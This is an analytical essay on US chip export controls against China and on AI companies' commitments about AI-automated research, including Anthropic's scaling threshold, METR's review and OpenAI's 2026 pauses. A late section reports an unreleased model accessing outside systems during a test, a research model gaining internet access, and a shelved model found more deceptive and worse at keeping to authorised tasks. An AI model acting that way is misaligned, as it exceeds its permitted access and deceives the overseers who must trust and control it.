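Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so in H100 equivalents Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 to 23 million). At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it is 6%. David Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei makes about 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States.

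Without foreign parts, Huawei would be much further behind. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of this year's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11%. China also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and probably won't have its own until after 2030.

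After 2028 the gap could narrow quickly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, which is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028. If Nvidia doubles its output between those years, Huawei would make 6% to 9% as much as Nvidia in 2030. To match Nvidia by 2035, Huawei would have to increase that percentage by 62% to 76% a year. This would be hard, but slower than its rise from 1% between 2028 and 2030. A Chinese lead in chips before 2030 therefore looks very unlikely, but the outcome Ord worries about for 2035 remains possible.

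Huawei's production supplies only part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Whether the controls caused the catch-up

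Chinese progress in chips counts against the controls only to the extent that the controls sped it up. Supporters such as FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, say China would have built up its industry anyway. FDD points out that Beijing has been funding the effort since 2014. Critics reply that the controls made Chinese companies take the effort more seriously. Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America* argues that the controls convinced companies and officials that self-sufficiency had become necessary, and says Huawei executives have openly acknowledged the role of US policy.

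Both can be right, and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* supports a position between them. It says the controls strengthened China's long-standing drive to make its own chips, while the equipment restrictions kept it from producing chips much more advanced than the 7-nanometre level. It also says China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but this is weak evidence for the controls' effect because the October rules were in force for less than a quarter of that year.

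The extra demand for Chinese chips is easier to see. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Huawei can spend some of the $12 billion it expects in AI chip revenue on better chips. Epoch AI also describes how Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips expose faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. This process is at an early stage. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

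Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner China will make competitive chips because of the controls. It could be one or two years, or five. If AI timelines are long, the case against the controls depends heavily on the answer.

### Which arguments depend on the date

In some respects, DeepSeek approached the performance of leading American models at lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who were short of chips found ways to use them more efficiently. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), the best-known defence of the controls. He thought DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that companies spend such savings on training more capable models. He argued that they would therefore still need chips, and that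 AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of them.

That part of the dispute hardly depends on dates, but the next step in Amodei's argument does. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips by then, only the United States and its allies would have this AI at first. They might then use it to develop still better AI and make a temporary lead last. (As the head of Anthropic, Amodei also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors.) If the same AI arrives when China makes as many good chips as the United States, there may be no lead to extend. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raises a similar objection. He doubts that the controls can work if the important advances take a decade or more.

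Lost revenue also matters more if AI comes late. ITIF's *Export controls chip away US AI leadership* (2025) reports that the H20 restriction cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, and argues that American chipmakers need global sales to pay for their next products. A company with Nvidia's revenue can absorb one such loss, but ten years without Chinese customers might weaken American chip research and give Huawei more money for its own.

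Smuggling makes the controls less useful no matter when AI arrives. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rapidly growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce. Smuggled Nvidia chips may also take some business from Huawei, so poorly enforced controls could do less good early on but also less harm later.

The essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that chip policy fails on any timeline. If AI comes soon, the policy is too late, and if it comes late, countries will win by using AI well rather than by controlling chip production. After discussion with readers, its author conceded that export controls would probably matter. The argument that policy would come too late is much more convincing for building factories, which takes years, than for stopping a shipment.

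### An illustrative calculation

In Greenblatt's figures, 40% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2033, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. Suppose export controls do a fixed amount of good per percentage point of importance in the first period, have no effect in the second, and do a fixed amount of harm per point in the third. Because the first and last periods have equal weight, the controls are worth having only if the good per point is greater than the harm per point. The table shows what happens if ten points move between those two periods.

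| Importance before 2033 | Importance after 2036 | Benefit needed per point, as a multiple of the harm | Net value if each is 1 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.6 | +20 |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | 1.67 | −20 |

A ten-point shift therefore reverses the decision only if the benefit is between 0.6 and 1.67 times the harm. An official who thinks the benefit is twice the harm should support the controls in all three cases. For an official whose estimate falls inside that range, a change in forecasts as large as Greenblatt's eleven-point update in the spring could reverse the decision.

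The date when the harm begins also matters, and it depends mostly on chips. If China gains the advantage in 2033 instead of 2037, the harm covers 60 points of importance and the benefit has to be 1.5 times as large. Moving eight points from the early period to the late one would have the same effect.

The example also treats the periods as independent, which they aren't if Amodei is right that an early lead could last. Suppose half the importance after 2036 comes from scenarios in which AI arrived before 2033 and the United States kept its lead. China's chip factories would do little harm in those scenarios, so only 20 points would count against the controls. To break even, the controls would then need a benefit only half as large as the harm.

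### When a timeline estimate is worth paying for

Suppose the government thinks the first and last rows of the table are equally likely, and the benefit and harm per point are both 1. Without more information, the controls have an expected value of zero. With a perfect forecast, the government would impose them only in the first case, and the expected value would be 10. A forecast that was right three times in four would be worth 5. If the benefit were twice the harm, even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the decision.

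Learning how much the controls speed up China's industry could be worth more than the perfect forecast. Suppose importance is split evenly, as in the middle row, and the harm is either 0 per point, because China would have built the industry anyway, or 2. Finding out which would be worth 20 points, twice as much as the forecast. The numbers are invented, but opinions about the harm do vary that widely. Researchers can check part of the answer every year by counting the memory and chips that Chinese factories produce.

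The cost of getting the answer matters far less than whether the government can still act on it. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, for example, is about $23 million a year, less than half a percent of what the H20 restriction cost Nvidia.

A good timeline estimate would have been most valuable before October 2022, while Chinese companies still expected to keep buying American chips. Much of the harm from the controls may now be irreversible. Washington began considering licences for the H200 in January 2026, yet Chinese suppliers were under pressure to meet up to 80% of the country's demand. Beijing has little reason to rely on American chips when Washington has changed its rules so often. If four-fifths of the late harm will happen whatever Washington does next, keeping the controls is the better choice in every row of the table. Even in the last row, the benefit would be 30 points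 and the avoidable harm only 10. A new forecast should therefore seldom change an official's mind about selling China the best chips.

A better estimate of when AI research will be fully automated could change what the United States asks of its allies. One Senate proposal would compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. New restrictions on chipmaking equipment would take several years to affect China's AI systems. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, they would come too late, and officials should focus on policing data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. If it takes until 2035, restricting equipment may be the best way to stop the chip controls from backfiring. Allies won't agree to everything at once, so an official deciding what to ask for first has good reason to pay for a better estimate.

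## An AI company's choice: letting AI do AI research

An AI company can decide in advance what it will do once AI reaches a certain ability, without having to forecast when AI will take over its research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, described this approach in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A company promises that if its models gain a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it will have specific protections in place. It also promises to delay releasing the models, or even developing them, if the protections aren't ready.

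People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the dangerous ability in 2027 will want the promise made soon, while someone who expects it in 2050 has little reason to object, since keeping the promise would involve almost no sacrifice for decades. The promise can also work when a forecast is wrong. The AI Futures Project's model had made a speed-up by November look very unlikely, so a company that used it to schedule precautions would probably have been late, while a company that had tied its precautions to the speed-up itself would only have had to notice it.

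### What the companies promised

Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks the policy's threshold for AI research into two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's contribution must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

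Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and better methods, and researchers speed up only the improvement in methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which is correct if they supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the pace takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra guesses that it would now take about ten times the labour, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

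A company that took "doubling" to mean doubling its researchers' output would therefore declare the threshold met much too early. Anthropic's February 2026 wording referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers found it unclear, and Anthropic published a more precise definition in April.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a superhuman research agent or from a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls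 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

A doubling in speed could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase. Waiting for the fivefold increase would also be risky. Unless OpenAI had already identified a superhuman research agent, it could apply the test only after three months at that speed, which would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

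### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering February to July. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Its best tests of research tasks were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly acknowledged AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

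METR also saw a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

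In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes. Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

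Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported an eightfold rise in a cruder measure, the code each engineer contributed per day, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on the 5th. Five days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

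The first filing was already a little odd. If expecting progress to double is enough to meet the threshold, a company that expects this to happen imminently has met it. Anthropic could argue otherwise only because of the word "may".

### What METR measured

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't try the unreleased models. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the pace since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier pace. It draws on Brinsa and on Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

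| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The overall judgement also draws on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers where missing evidence mattered to its conclusions, but admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would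 be ideal".

Even from the visible figures, it's unclear whether Anthropic met the threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.6-fold. If AI was already helping a lot in 2025, the correct baseline might be lower and the speed-up larger. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

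### Whether AI was the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other about AI's share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. His argument is about the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final model. A company whose researchers can suddenly run many more experiments has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

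(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, tripling the pace with labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, three times as much of each is enough. Anthropic's researchers may therefore have gained much less from AI than Cotra's tenfold estimate suggests. But Anthropic would have bought the extra compute largely because AI made it useful, so how much of the speedup is due to AI depends partly on whether that compute is counted as AI's contribution. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and AI might meet that standard if it accounted for 40% of the extra speed.

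A rival explanation would weaken the claim more: Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason at length that OpenAI got a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Nobody credited AI coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and has been roughly steady since.

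If so, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level until something else changes. If AI is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. Another year of data might show which explanation is right, but a company that waited for it would lose most of the value of an early warning.

### Observed or expected

Expecting a doubling is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, so the company still needs a forecast to apply it. The forecast only has to cover the next few months, and it doesn't depend on whether AI transforms the economy in 2032 or 2050.

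The date when a company declares the threshold met can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the old pace of progress, and progress is now at 1.4 times that pace, with the multiple rising by 0.1 a month. A company that waits to observe the doubling will declare the threshold met in six months. One that looks three months ahead will declare it in three months, and one that looks six months ahead will declare it today. Two honest companies with the same data and the same written threshold could therefore act half a year apart.

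Waiting to observe the doubling has another drawback. Researchers measure pace over months, so they may recognize a doubling well after it happens. If a company's pace rises steadily from one to three times its old level between January and December, it doubles around the end of June, but someone who relies on the average for the year will not announce the doubling until December, about six months late.

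Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met almost four months later. If AI progress was twice as fast as before, that delay covered nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

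Slow measurement was only part of the reason. Anthropic had an estimate just below two in August but published only the more reassuring part of what it believed. If it had said "roughly two" then, members of Congress would have had the figure when they debated AI safeguards in September.

Short-range forecasts can fail too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company that relied on either forecast would have put off setting its threshold. But forecasters can check these predictions within months, which gives them a good chance of improving.

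### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without waiting for AI research to reach any particular speed. On 18 August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

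It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

A better forecast of AGI wouldn't have changed any of these decisions. An incident prompted each pause, and test results kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. A company can hardly dispute that an incident happened, but by then the controls have already failed. Tests can catch a problem earlier if somebody has thought to test for it.

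The September pause could be short because OpenAI knew what to fix. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A company that learns its research is going twice as fast has no such obvious fix.

Withholding a model from release also does little to slow AI research if the company can still use it internally. Anthropic's "Model 2" appears to be stronger than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release it but wasn't slowing development broadly. OpenAI now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before its release. The earlier review matters more here because it comes before the model can help build its successor.

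### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic wrote its threshold, collected the data, decided when it had met the threshold and chose which evidence the public could see. Its record shows why outside review matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely.

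The evidence was better by autumn, but METR's staff polls were still informal. Employees voted with emoji on Slack, and on average said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. An employee who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for a training run.

Anthropic deserves some credit for what it disclosed. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. Anthropic also let METR publish a finding that cast doubt on Anthropic's own report. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

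But Anthropic could refuse any request for data, and another company could refuse to give METR any access. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. Officials could then read the missing evidence without Anthropic revealing it to competitors, which would address its stated reason for hiding it.

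Anthropic made its plainest statement in a securities filing, where investors can sue over misleading claims. That may be a coincidence, but companies would probably report their thresholds more carefully if every report carried the same legal risk.

### Whether a warning leaves enough time

A threshold is useful only if it leaves the company enough time to prepare. Suppose a company needs new controls in place before AI speeds up progress to four times its earlier pace, and the controls take nine months to build. If the speed-up doubles every year, a company that starts when progress is twice as fast has twelve months and finishes with three to spare. If the speed-up doubles every six months, it finishes three months late. It would have had to start when progress was about 1.4 times as fast.

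METR's published estimates for a whole year of progress run from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could say with confidence when Anthropic passed 1.4. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that extrapolation is roughly right, a threshold set at a doubling comes too late for any protection that takes a year to build. To set the threshold correctly, a company has to forecast how fast the acceleration will grow.

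Karnofsky's version avoids this problem because a company that isn't ready has to stop until it is. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Its current policy centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work and published risk reports, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company that keeps going while it prepares can still pass the point of no return after truthfully reporting that it has met its threshold.

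A company that stopped alone would lose part of its lead, which is why Amodei wants his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to apply to every developer. OpenAI also says it will seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop. A shared rule would remove much of the competitive pressure, but the wait has to be long enough for someone to examine the model. METR published its assessment 85 days after starting it. A 90-day wait would barely have been long enough, and with a 60-day wait the company could have started using the new model before METR had finished.
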